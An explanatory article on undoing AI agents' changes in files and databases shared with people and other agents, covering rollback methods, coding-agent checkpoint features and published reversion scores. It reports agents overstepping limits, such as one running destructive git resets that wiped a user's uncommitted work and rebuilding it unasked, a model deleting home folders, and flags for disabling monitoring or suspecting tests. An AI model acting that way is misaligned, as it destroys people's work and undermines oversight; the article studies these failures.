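# Rolling back an AI agent's changes in environments shared with people and other agents

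## What does it mean to undo an agent's changes in a shared workspace?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code and sending messages to other agents. People use agents to edit code, fill in spreadsheets, change databases and manage servers. Much of this work takes place in a shared environment, meaning any files, data or services that more than one person or agent can read and change.

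When an agent makes a mistake in a shared workspace, someone has to undo it, and any attempt to do so is called rollback. Rollback is easy in a private file that nobody else has touched, because the owner can restore the old version. In a shared file, other people and agents have usually kept working since the mistake, so restoring the old version would remove their work. Some of that work may also depend on the mistake.

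### What an agent's action changes

An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which are requests the model generates to run a command, edit a file, query a database or send a message. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for coordinating several agents, divides these calls into reads and writes. A read returns a value that stays in the agent's context, even if the outside value later changes. The context is the running record of instructions, results and the model's own output that the model uses to work out each next step. A write alters the shared state. Overwriting a price sets the new value regardless of the old one, so doing it twice does no harm, but creating an order adds to what was there, so doing it twice leaves two orders.

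An agent's work leaves traces both in its context and in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, holds that an operator can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, whereas changes to the world are only partly recoverable, depending on the action. Undoing one can easily leave the other unchanged. If an agent enters a wrong price in a spreadsheet, clearing its conversation doesn't remove the price. Even after someone corrects the spreadsheet, any agent that has already read the wrong price still has it in context and will keep calculating with it until something prompts it to look again.

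### Two basic ways to go back

One way to undo an agent's changes is to restore a snapshot, or checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some state at one moment. Restoring overwrites the present state with the copy. This works without anyone understanding what went wrong, because the copy predates the mistake, but it also erases every other change made to that state since the copy was saved.

The other way is to apply an inverse, an operation that exactly cancels the change, such as deleting text that an agent inserted. Writing 120 over 100 destroys the 100, so someone has to record the old value first. Lyu and colleagues split every tool that writes into three parts, which save whatever the reversal will need, make the change, and reverse it on demand. Before a command deletes an entire database, for example, the first part dumps the database's tables and rows into a temporary folder.

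Automated planning research has a classical definition that covers both methods. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That definition works well for a single actor but breaks down when someone else is also writing. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three stricter conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state must exist, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

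They also tested undoing an agent's edit to a small text file after a second writer had changed a separate paragraph, using four variants of the file. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work all four times. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one all four times. When the later edit fell on the same line as the agent's, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide. The files were tiny and synthetic, and the edits came strictly one after another, so the experiment shows how a rollback can erase later work but not how often that happens.

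A database case from the same work is more telling. An agent creates a table, another writer adds a row to it, and someone undoes the agent's action by dropping the table. The database now matches its original state exactly, and the other writer's row is gone. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a rollback needs two separate checks, one that the mistaken effect has disappeared and one that later legitimate work has survived. The row was a concurrent change, one that someone else made between the snapshot and the rollback. (A change that vanishes because another writer overwrote it without having seen it is a lost update.)

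### The price sheet

A small example contains most of the difficulty. A team keeps a price sheet that people and agents all edit. Someone takes a snapshot of it, and then five things happen:

1. Agent A wrongly changes a unit price from 100 to 120.
2. A person corrects the product name.
3. Agent B reads the price and writes a quote of 240 for two units into the sheet.
4. The person enters a delivery date.
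5. Agent B emails the quote to a customer.

The team then spots the wrong price and wants to undo Agent A's change. The result depends on the method it uses.

| What the team does | Unit price | Product name | Delivery date | Quote in the sheet | Quote the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | corrected | entered | 240 | 240 |
| Restores the snapshot | 100 | wrong again | missing | missing | 240 |
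| Undoes only the price change | 100 | corrected | entered | 240 | 240 |
| Undoes the price change and whatever rests on it | 100 | corrected | entered | missing | 240 |
| Undoes the price change and has the quote written again | 100 | corrected | entered | 200 | 240 |

Restoring the snapshot deletes two pieces of the person's work that are unrelated to the price, and the person may not find out for some time. It also happens to remove the wrong quote.

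Undoing only the price change is a selective undo, which removes one chosen change and keeps the later ones. Nobody loses any work, but the sheet now shows a unit price of 100 beside a quote of 240 for two units, with no explanation of the discrepancy. The quote is a dependent change, a later change that read, built on or overwrote the result of an earlier one.

This outcome is easy to score as a success. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own supporting software, has a very similar test in which a legitimate change follows an unwanted one and only the unwanted one should be undone. To pass, the undo must reverse the unwanted effects, preserve the later ones and alter nothing else. A full restore fails because it loses the later change. The selective undo in the price sheet would pass if the quote counts as a legitimate later change, but the team would still have a wrong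 quote.

A cascade goes further and removes the dependent changes along with the mistake, then the changes that depend on those, and so on. In the price sheet, it removes the mistake and the quote but keeps the name and date. The sheet is consistent again, but someone has to redo the quote, and the team has lost its record of an offer a customer already has. If other people had based a monthly total and a stock order on that quote, the cascade would have removed those too.

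Re-execution runs the dependent action again on corrected data instead of deleting it, so that Agent B reads 100 and writes 200. Brown and Patterson (2003) used the same idea in *Undo for Operators*, where they built an e-mail store whose administrators could undo their own errors. After the repair, the software replayed the users' logged actions, and it tracked and compensated for any inconsistency that had become visible outside the system. The slides *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, about the same Berkeley work, summarize the procedure as rewind, repair and redo.

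*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies a narrower version to agents that have acted on a faulty item in their memory. The method traces which steps may have relied on the item, sets aside any that have independent, trusted support, and replays only the remaining ones that affect the answer. In the price sheet example, if Agent B also had a signed contract with the customer at 120 a unit, the quote would be right whatever the sheet showed, and deleting or recalculating the quote would be a new mistake.

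### The email

The last column of the table never changes because the email is an external effect, a result outside the system that no rollback can reverse. The only option left is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. A refund is the usual example. Here, the compensating action would be a second email that withdraws the quote of 240 and offers 200. The customer has still seen the higher figure and may have acted on it.

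Database researchers described this pattern in 1987 and called it sagas. *POLAR* lists agent systems that now use it, including SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. How far compensation counts as undoing depends partly on the definition. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable when a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded cost. They classify anything an agent deliberately sends to outsiders as irreversible, their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Under that rule, sending the quote is irreversible even if an apology follows.

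Such actions look rare. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not inspect the underlying data by hand and that some of the calls may have been simulations. The classification also considers each call in isolation, so it could miss cases like Agent A's price change, which was trivial to reverse on its own but had effects that were harder to undo once another agent read the price and sent the result to somebody else.

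Restoring the agent can even make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several works, mostly preprints, on returning agents to earlier checkpoints. The agent may repeat external actions it has already taken unless the system keeps a record of them. If the team returned Agent B to the moment before it sent the email, the customer could well receive a second one.

### What the team has to know

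The numbered list above shows the team who made each change, but real workspaces often lack such a clear record. A spreadsheet cell, for example, holds a value but not the name of whoever entered it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, warns that when a person and an agent modify the same file simultaneously, the session record may show inconsistent file states and attributions. *Cassette-Editor* (2026), an editor for media timelines, keeps agent and user changes in one history and refuses manual edits while the agent holds the right to commit changes. This keeps the record clean, but the person has to wait. It also doesn't settle whose work an agent may remove, because the agent can undo whole steps regardless of who made them.

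The team also has to know which changes depend on which. Agent B's quote depends on the price because Agent B read the price, but a log that records only writes would show no connection between 120 in one cell and 240 in another. The corrected product name also came after the mistake but does not depend on it, so the order of changes is a poor guide to which ones depend on the mistake.

Then somebody has to decide what happens to the dependent changes. Software might find the stale quote, but whether to delete, recalculate or honour it is a commercial decision, and the person who noticed the wrong price may not have the authority to make it. According to *Reflections on Undo*, even a single user may find that an undo leads to a different state than they predicted, partly because undo has several interpretations. In a shared sheet, people with different interpretations may never have spoken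 to each other. The word "rollback" also has more than one meaning. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it means returning the agent's execution to a checkpoint and also running compensating actions for effects that have already occurred. Other systems use it for restoring files. A report that a rollback succeeded could therefore match any row of the table except the top one.

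### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Colleagues overwrote each other's spreadsheets long before AI agents existed, but agents work faster and do more between human checks. On the computing clusters studied in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), agents took a median of 16.3 minutes to resubmit a job, compared with 30.1 minutes for people. In the Claude Code sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) draws on, the coding agent made an average of 52.4 tool calls and users wrote an average of 5.8 messages, or about nine calls per message.

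Agents can also run for a long time. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, but that the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Lyu and colleagues note that some agents run for hours or days. The longer the gap between the snapshot and the discovery of a mistake, the more time others have to read from or write to the same place.

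Agents also read widely, searching entire code repositories and listing everything in a server cluster before they begin. Almost any later action might therefore depend on almost any earlier change, and working out which ones do is laborious. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions, and found that the works paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving that state than to governing or recovering it. The paper calls rollback the rarest capability in the whole cycle of managing state.

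Several agents may also run at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Outside the company, roughly two thirds of users ran no overlapping tasks in the week the study examined. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one task at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more. OpenAI is not a typical workplace, but its figures give some indication of what heavy use looks like.

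Lyu and colleagues recorded this happening on a live server cluster. A faulty release had left several services running a bad version of their software. One agent was assigned to find and repair them. Another was assigned to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic. The second agent read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. The first agent had listed the services before the copy existed, so it repaired only the originals, at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, and neither had made an error of reasoning. As in the price sheet example, the source was corrected but a copy that depended on it was not. The canary sat idle on the bad version and would have raised no alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

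## Why does restoring a snapshot erase other people's work?

Restoring the price sheet erased two unrelated pieces of a person's work because a restore is a write that replaces the current version, whatever it contains.

The same thing can happen between two people with no agent involved. Suppose two colleagues open a price sheet at 9:00. One enters a delivery date and saves at 9:05. The other, whose copy still has no delivery date, corrects a product name and saves at 9:10. The second save erases the date, although nobody decided to delete it. This is called a lost update. Restoring a snapshot causes one in the same way, because the snapshot is an outdated copy, perhaps days old, and the rollback saves it over everyone's later changes.

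Restoring a snapshot discards every change made since it was taken, including other people's. Call the state at the snapshot x₀ and the later changes c₁ to cₙ, in order. The current state is cₙ(…c₂(c₁(x₀))), with each change applied to the result of the one before. If c₁ is the agent's mistake, the team wants cₙ(…c₂(x₀)), which keeps everything except the mistake. A restore gives it x₀, however many people have edited the sheet since. Taking snapshots more often protects work done before the mistake but not work done after it, because every later snapshot contains the mistake too.

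Monperrus, who built a tool for people and coding agents to edit the same folder, uses the term "lost update" for any case where one of them overwrites the other. He calls replacing a whole file the worst case, because the second write always replaces the first. He gives an example from Antigravity, Google's coding editor, whose autosave can write an empty file just before the agent saves its text there. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips its own write, so the text is lost. That conflict occurs only when the two writes happen within moments of each other, but restoring a snapshot can overwrite days of work.

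### The size of the restored unit

How much work a restore erases depends on how much data it puts back. Suppose the price sheet is a text file with one line per product, in a project folder on a shared disk. At noon Agent A wrongly changes the price of a lamp from 100 to 120. During the afternoon an accountant saves an invoice in another folder, a designer saves a new logo in the project folder, and a colleague adds a product to the price file. Someone else corrects the spelling of the lamp's name. Then a buyer phones the supplier and changes the lamp's price to 110. In the evening the team restores the noon snapshot.

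| What the team restores | Invoice | Logo | New product | Lamp's name | Buyer's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole disk | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| The project folder | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| The price file | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| The lamp's line | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| The lamp's price alone | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost |

In a database, the line corresponds to a row and the price to a single column value. Restoring a smaller unit preserves four of the five changes but can't preserve the buyer's, because the buyer and the agent both changed the price. The buyer had already replaced the mistaken price, so the restore swaps a current price for an outdated one.

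Restoring single files or lines also has drawbacks. It only works if someone has recorded which ones the agent changed, whereas restoring a whole disk also removes side effects nobody noticed. Some changes may also need to be undone together. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a design document that examines the source code of three coding agents, notes that an agent can change five to ten files in one turn and argues that an undo has to cover all of them or none.

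### Checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents make these trade-offs visible because most of them now save checkpoints automatically. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, changed its approach during 2026. In June it still took a snapshot of the whole workspace at every prompt, using Git, the version-control tool that records a project's history as a series of commits. To rewind, it returned to the recorded commit, deleted files that had not existed then and restored modified files. GitHub warned users that rewinding would also revert their own manual edits and the effects of shell commands, and that they could not undo it. The rewind would also have deleted any file that a colleague or a second agent had created in that folder since the snapshot.

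A narrower rewind first appeared as an experiment, according to NewReleases' *github/copilot-cli v1.0.63*. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) announced a rewind that restores the files Copilot changed "while preserving subsequent edits". The tool now compares each of those files with what Copilot last wrote there. If they differ, it skips the file and tells the user. In September, GitHub's page still included the old warning about restoring the entire workspace alongside the new description, so a careful reader could believe either.

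Claude Code also saves a checkpoint at every prompt, but only for files that the agent changes with its own editing tools. Anthropic states that checkpoints normally don't capture a user's manual changes or edits from other sessions, unless they touch the same files. A rewind can therefore erase other people's edits to those files, though not to others, and Anthropic describes no comparison like GitHub's that would protect them. A rewind also doesn't reverse changes that the agent made through shell commands, including destructive Git commands, and it usually doesn't reverse edits by subagents, the helper agents that a session starts.

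Codex once had an undo command that worked from a hidden Git commit made before each turn. OpenOxide found a test in Codex's source code that confirms the undo overwrites whatever the user edited after the agent's turn, which shows that OpenAI's developers chose this behaviour. OpenAI later removed the command. In April, Vaughan (2026, *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*) reported that version 0.125 of the terminal program had no production-ready replacement, though later versions may have one. Lin added a rollback command to Codex's source code (*feat(app-server): thread/rollback API (#8454)*), but it only drops recent turns from the agent's context. The program that calls it has to revert the files.

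The Codex desktop app lets the user choose what to revert. OpenAI's *Review* says the app's review pane shows the state of the whole repository, including the user's own changes and any other uncommitted ones, though the user can narrow the view to the agent's last turn. OpenAI's *Codex app features* says users can revert an entire file or only a chunk of it. Someone who reverts an entire file in the whole-repository view could easily discard a colleague's uncommitted lines along with the agent's.

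Cursor, another coding editor, can run several agent threads at once in the same folder. In August 2026 a user complained on its forum (*Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*) that reverting one chat had undone the work of others. A Cursor staff member confirmed that each chat keeps its own snapshots of individual files, and that a revert puts those files back as that chat saved them, "overwriting what other threads may have written to the same files." The staff member called this a known limitation with no date for a fix, and suggested looking for lost edits in the editor's local history, committing before starting parallel tasks, and giving each thread a separate working copy.

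| Product | What a rewind puts back | Later edits by the user or another session |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, June 2026 | The whole workspace | Erased |
| Copilot CLI, September 2026 | Files Copilot changed | Kept, because it skips files that have changed since |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Files its editing tools changed | Safe in other files, exposed in the same ones |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Files in that chat's checkpoint | Overwritten in the same files |
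| Codex's former undo | The state before the agent's turn | Overwritten, by design |
| Codex app | The file or chunk the user picks | The user has to tell them apart from the agent's |

The Cursor complaint was not the first. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, count four Cursor issues under the heading "Undo reverts unrelated agents". Users of other products have reported related losses. In one *Bug Report* about Antigravity, a user restoring to an earlier message expected files that the agent had touched in later turns to return to their older contents, but Antigravity offered to delete them. Google's staff later replied that the issue should be resolved. These reports establish that the failure happens, but they can't show how common it is, because people post when they lose work and nobody in these threads counts the restores that went well.

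A product can also make the loss recoverable. According to OpenOxide, the open-source coding agent OpenCode takes a new snapshot just before it reverts, so the user can change their mind. According to OpenCode, its undo restores only the files that its records attribute to the agent's completed steps, rather than the whole project. But returning to the pre-revert snapshot is another restore, and could erase any changes people have made to those files since the revert.

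### Undoing changes to a shared database

Checkpoints on a user's own computer don't cover a remote database. An agent can often send commands to that database but can't take a snapshot of it. Restoring a full backup, if the operator had one, would erase the changes that every customer and colleague had made since the backup.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, built a system that handles both sides together. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, and Planarian takes ordinary snapshots of that. Requests to outside services pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The researchers built a working version for databases. Whenever the agent sends a command that changes data, the proxy turns it into three:

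1. It saves the affected rows as they are before the change, known as the pre-image.
2. It runs the agent's original command.
3. It records the keys, or unique identifiers, of the rows the command affected, known as the post-image.

All three run as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. The proxy also logs an action that would undo the command. This action writes back the saved copies of rows the agent deleted or modified, and uses the recorded keys to delete rows the agent added. The proxy rejects any command it can't make reversible before it runs. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, applies the logged actions in reverse order, and restores the local files and programs. The order matters because two commands may have changed the same row, and only the copy saved for the earlier command holds the original value.

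Rolling back with Planarian is much more precise than restoring a database backup, and it adds little time. Guo and colleagues replayed an agent's recorded requests from 50 database tasks and found that Planarian added 3% to the total time, including snapshots after every request and the final rollback. Database requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were such a small part of the work that the slowdown accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time.

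Guo and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if no other user of the service affects the data that the agent can read or change. A shared workspace violates that condition by definition. Suppose row 7 of a price table holds the lamp, with its name still misspelled, and a buyer updates the row after the agent does.

| Step | Row 7 afterwards | What the proxy has saved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Desk lmap, 100 | nothing |
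| The agent sets the price to 120 | Desk lmap, 120 | Desk lmap, 100 |
| The buyer corrects the name and enters the supplier's price of 110 | Desk lamp, 110 | Desk lmap, 100 |
| The team rolls back the agent, and the proxy writes the saved row back | Desk lmap, 100 | |

Restoring the snapshot erases both of the buyer's corrections. If the proxy wrote back only the price column, the spelling would survive, but the corrected price of 110 would still be lost. Rolling back an added row can also erase other people's work. If the agent creates an order and a colleague fills in the delivery address, the rollback deletes the order by its key and removes the address with it, much as dropping the table did in Waghmare and Sufi's test. The proxy's lock makes requests that pass through it run one at a time, but changes a buyer makes in the company's web form bypass the proxy.

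The test behind the 3% figure measured how long one agent's requests took, so it has no bearing on this. Planarian suits an agent that works alone on its own data, such as a test copy of a database, where nobody else's changes could be lost.

### Comparing before restoring

The simplest protection is to check whether anyone has been there since. The software keeps two values for each change, the old one and the one the agent wrote. Before restoring, it reads the current value. If that still equals what the agent wrote, the software puts the old value back, and otherwise it refuses and reports the difference. In a database the whole check fits into one command:

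`UPDATE prices SET price = 100 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 120`

The database then reports how many rows it changed. If it changed none, someone else has changed the price since the agent's command. Combining the check and the write prevents a colleague from saving a new price between the two. Planarian would need a small addition to do this, since its post-image records which rows the agent's command affected but not the values the command left there.

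Copilot CLI's September version applies the same idea to whole files. Aider, another open-source coding agent, in effect does the same. According to OpenOxide, Aider commits the user's uncommitted edits separately before the agent starts, then commits the agent's work. Its undo runs only if the latest commit is the agent's, nobody has edited the affected files since that commit, and nobody has pushed it to a shared server.

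When Aider finds a clash, it refuses the whole undo, so the mistake remains but the files still match each other. Copilot skips the clashing file and restores the rest. If the agent renamed a product in both the price file and a web page, and a colleague has since edited the page, Copilot's rewind restores the old name in the price file and leaves the new name on the page. But it does list the skipped files for the user.

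An unguarded restore erases more work when the unit it restores is larger. If the restore first checks whether the unit has changed since the agent's edit, a larger unit leads to more refusals instead. When the unit is a whole file, for example, a colleague's typo fix thirty lines away is enough to block the restore, and the agent's mistake stays until somebody removes it by hand. Comparing line by line would let many of these restores through.

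If the guard refuses the rollback, someone also has to settle the conflict. When the guard finds 110 where the agent wrote 120, you can't tell from the number alone where it came from. If the supplier quoted 110, the price is right and should stay. If the buyer took a discount of 10 off the agent's 120, the right price is 90. Only the buyer knows which happened, and the buyer may not be available to ask.

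The check can also pass when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent edits a report, a person adds a paragraph, and the agent then changes a sentence elsewhere in it. The file now matches what the agent last wrote, including the person's paragraph. According to GitHub's description of the rule, rewinding to before the agent's first edit would restore the file and delete that paragraph. Comparing after each of the agent's edits, instead of only the last, would catch this. It is harder to catch the case where the buyer phones the supplier, learns that the lamp really does cost 120 now, and leaves the cell as it is. The guard finds no difference and puts back 100.

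The check also covers only the place the agent wrote to. In the original price sheet, a check on the unit price would pass and the price would return to 100, but Agent B's quote would stay at 240 because it is in a different cell.

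## How well do today's agents revert their own changes?

Copilot CLI and Aider can check for later edits because their software records what the agent wrote. Often, though, the user skips the undo feature and types "that didn't work, take out everything you did". The model then has to undo its own work by editing files or running commands in a folder that also holds the user's edits.

Suppose Git tracks the price file. The user has added a product to it and written a new file of notes, but hasn't committed either. An agent then reformats the prices in the same file and creates a script to check them. The user dislikes the result and asks the agent to undo its work. Running `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` would remove the agent's changes, but it would also remove the user's. The first command returns every tracked file to the last commit, which erases the new product, and the second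 deletes untracked files and folders, including the notes.

| What the agent does | Agent's reformatting | Agent's script | User's new product | User's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | still there | still there | kept | kept |
| Runs `git reset --hard` | gone | still there | lost | kept |
| Runs both commands | gone | gone | lost | lost |
| Removes only its own lines and its own script | gone | gone | kept | kept |

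The last commit predates both the user's edits and the agent's, so resetting to it erases both. Git usually can't recover the lost work because it never stored a copy.

### Why taking work back is harder than leaving it alone

An agent can preserve all of the user's edits by doing nothing, but to revert its own changes it needs an exact list of what to delete.

The agent's context should contain that list, but long sessions exceed the context's size limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, handles this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a shorter summary. A summary such as "reformatted the price file" doesn't include the old text. The agent may also have changed files it never opened, for instance by running a formatting tool over the whole folder. It can use Git to compare the folder with the last commit, but Git lists the user's uncommitted edits and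 the agent's together, without showing who made each one.

A user's edits and an agent's edits can also mix within a single line. Say the last commit has `lamp, 100`. The user corrects this to `desk lamp, 100`, and the agent reformats it as `desk lamp, 100.00`. Rolling back the agent's edit should restore the user's version, but that version is in neither the last commit nor the current file, so the agent has to remember it or work it out.

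A reset avoids this effort with one short command. It leaves a tidy folder that probably still runs, so an agent that checks its work afterwards may find nothing wrong.

Prejsnar (2026), in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, reported a case of this on Cursor's forum. The user, who had many uncommitted changes in a Java program, asked the agent for a large restructuring and told it not to stop until it had finished every item. The agent started several subagents, which wrote to overlapping files in the same folder and overwrote each other's changes. According to the report, recovery commands like `git reset --hard` and `git clean` then wiped the user's earlier uncommitted work, along with policy files that nobody had committed. The agent went on to rebuild the lost work without asking.

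A Cursor staff member blamed the combination of Auto-Run, a setting that lets the agent run terminal commands without approval, and subagents that shared a folder with no rules about who could write where. Written project rules had not prevented the damage, and the staff member agreed that rules alone don't reliably stop an agent. Some details are uncertain because the staff member cited no session log and the user didn't specify which commands ran, but the staff member said Cursor had seen this before. The session used a version of Grok 4.5, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

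### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), a safety report on the model, states that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a run. It gives no rates or explanation. One plausible reason is that an agent expects to find a file as it left it, so it treats an unfamiliar change as a fault to clean up. An agent may also run commands that delete data in response to innocent requests, such as OpenAI's examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch".

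OpenAI tried to train GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert users' edits, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. While GPT-5.3-Codex worked, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. GPT-5.3-Codex received a reward if it finished the run without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

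OpenAI built a test of "destructive action avoidance" to check whether this had worked. It measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but adds that 12% of cases still go wrong.

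However, a model can earn this reward by never reverting anything, so training on it teaches restraint but not how to revert the model's own changes.

### Scores for reverting

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the company trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting "implicit, simulated user work". "Implicit" presumably means that nobody told the agent which edits belonged to the user. OpenAI then tested this on long, difficult runs and reported two scores, which it doesn't define. "Perfect reversion" appears to measure whether the agent undid all of its own work and nothing else, and "user work preserved" appears to measure whether the user's edits survived.

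OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gives results for four models:

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had just learned to leave users' edits alone, and it did so much better than its predecessor while working on a task. That apparently didn't carry over to reverting its own work, which it almost never did cleanly. When reverting, it preserved the user's work even less often than its predecessor did. It scored 0.08 on preserving user work, and doing nothing would have earned full marks, so it was actively removing or damaging the user's edits.

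Perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, but the score for preserving user work, which matters more to anyone sharing a folder with an agent, rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still harmed the user's work in about 43% of them.

Every model scores lower on perfect reversion than on user work preserved, as would be expected if a reversion counts as perfect only when the user's work survives. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 reverted all of its own changes in about a third of the runs where it kept the user's edits (0.18 out of 0.53), and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine tenths (0.52 out of 0.57). GPT-5.5 would then be far better than GPT-5.4 at fully reverting its own changes, though only slightly better at preserving the user's work.

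OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and doesn't state how many runs each score covers or give a margin of error, so a drop from 0.09 to 0.01 could be a real decline or a few unlucky cases. It is also unclear how closely the tests resemble the training. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledges that its tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) came from the same data as the training and so don't show whether the skill generalizes. It doesn't say whether the same is true of its reversion tests. The runs were deliberately hard, so an agent asked to undo two edits from five minutes ago would probably do much better than 0.52.

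### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI changed how it tests whether agents overwrite users' changes and data. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had evaluated and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. It trained the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to avoid overwriting data even without those prompts. The new test plants user changes and data in the agent's workspace as traps and checks whether the agent overwrites them. A combined score also requires the agent to complete its task correctly.

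| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The combined score is more informative, because an agent can avoid every overwrite by giving up early. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases, but it also produced a correct result in only half of those. The cheaper models did worse on both measures, which is a concern for anyone who uses a large model to direct several small ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's avoidance score was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI removed the cautionary prompts at the same time, so the comparison may understate the effect of the newer training.

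None of this tests whether GPT-5.6 can revert its own changes. OpenAI's section on destructive actions has no reversion scores for the GPT-5.6 models, so they could be better or worse at it than GPT-5.5.

After the release, OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases in which the model deleted a user's home folder, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model was running with full access and no sandbox, and it deleted the folder by accident while trying to change the setting that tells programs where the folder is. OpenAI called it an honest mistake and said that system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent make destructive behaviour more likely. These accidents happened during other work and were not failed reversions, but they show that a model can score 0.83 on a test and still occasionally destroy far more than the test contains.

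OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. The safety and alignment sections of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not include the overwriting or reversion scores. OpenAI instead tested for destructive actions in workplace programs such as e-mail, messaging and project management, using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to cause mistakes. Without rules about when to ask for the user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. With those rules, which apply by default, no model in the comparison took a destructive action.

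OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both models redo the final turn, with another model simulating the results of tool calls. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. That category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling a monitoring system or uploading private files, so the figures don't measure lost work alone. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

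Astra's results are weak evidence about how well agents revert their own changes, because avoiding destructive actions in an e-mail program is a different skill from separating the agent's own lines from a colleague's, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved at one while getting worse at the other.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, describes the company's main alignment concern as the model taking dangerous, destructive or deceptive actions to reach a goal the user gave it. Anthropic calls this "reckless", meaning that the model ignores explicit or common-sense safety limits. Resetting a shared folder to finish a task would fit. But the category is much broader than reverting, and a low rate of recklessness wouldn't show that a model can reconstruct a line that two writers have changed.

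### More than one agent

OpenAI introduces its reversion test by describing workspaces that users "or even other agents" are changing, but in the test the agent had to protect a simulated user's work. Other agents make the task harder. Two copies of the same model write in a similar style and may commit under the same name, so an agent that has lost track of its edits has fewer clues to which ones are its own. Another agent may also keep writing during the reversion, or may already have built on code that the first agent is about to remove.

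The risk of damaging someone else's work also grows with the number of agents. If five agents in one folder each revert something once, and each has an independent 0.57 chance of leaving everyone else's work intact, all five would succeed only about 6% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because everyday reversions are probably easier than OpenAI's test and agents running the same model may well fail in the same situations. No published score gives a better estimate for a folder that several agents share.

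## How can one edit be undone while later edits stay?

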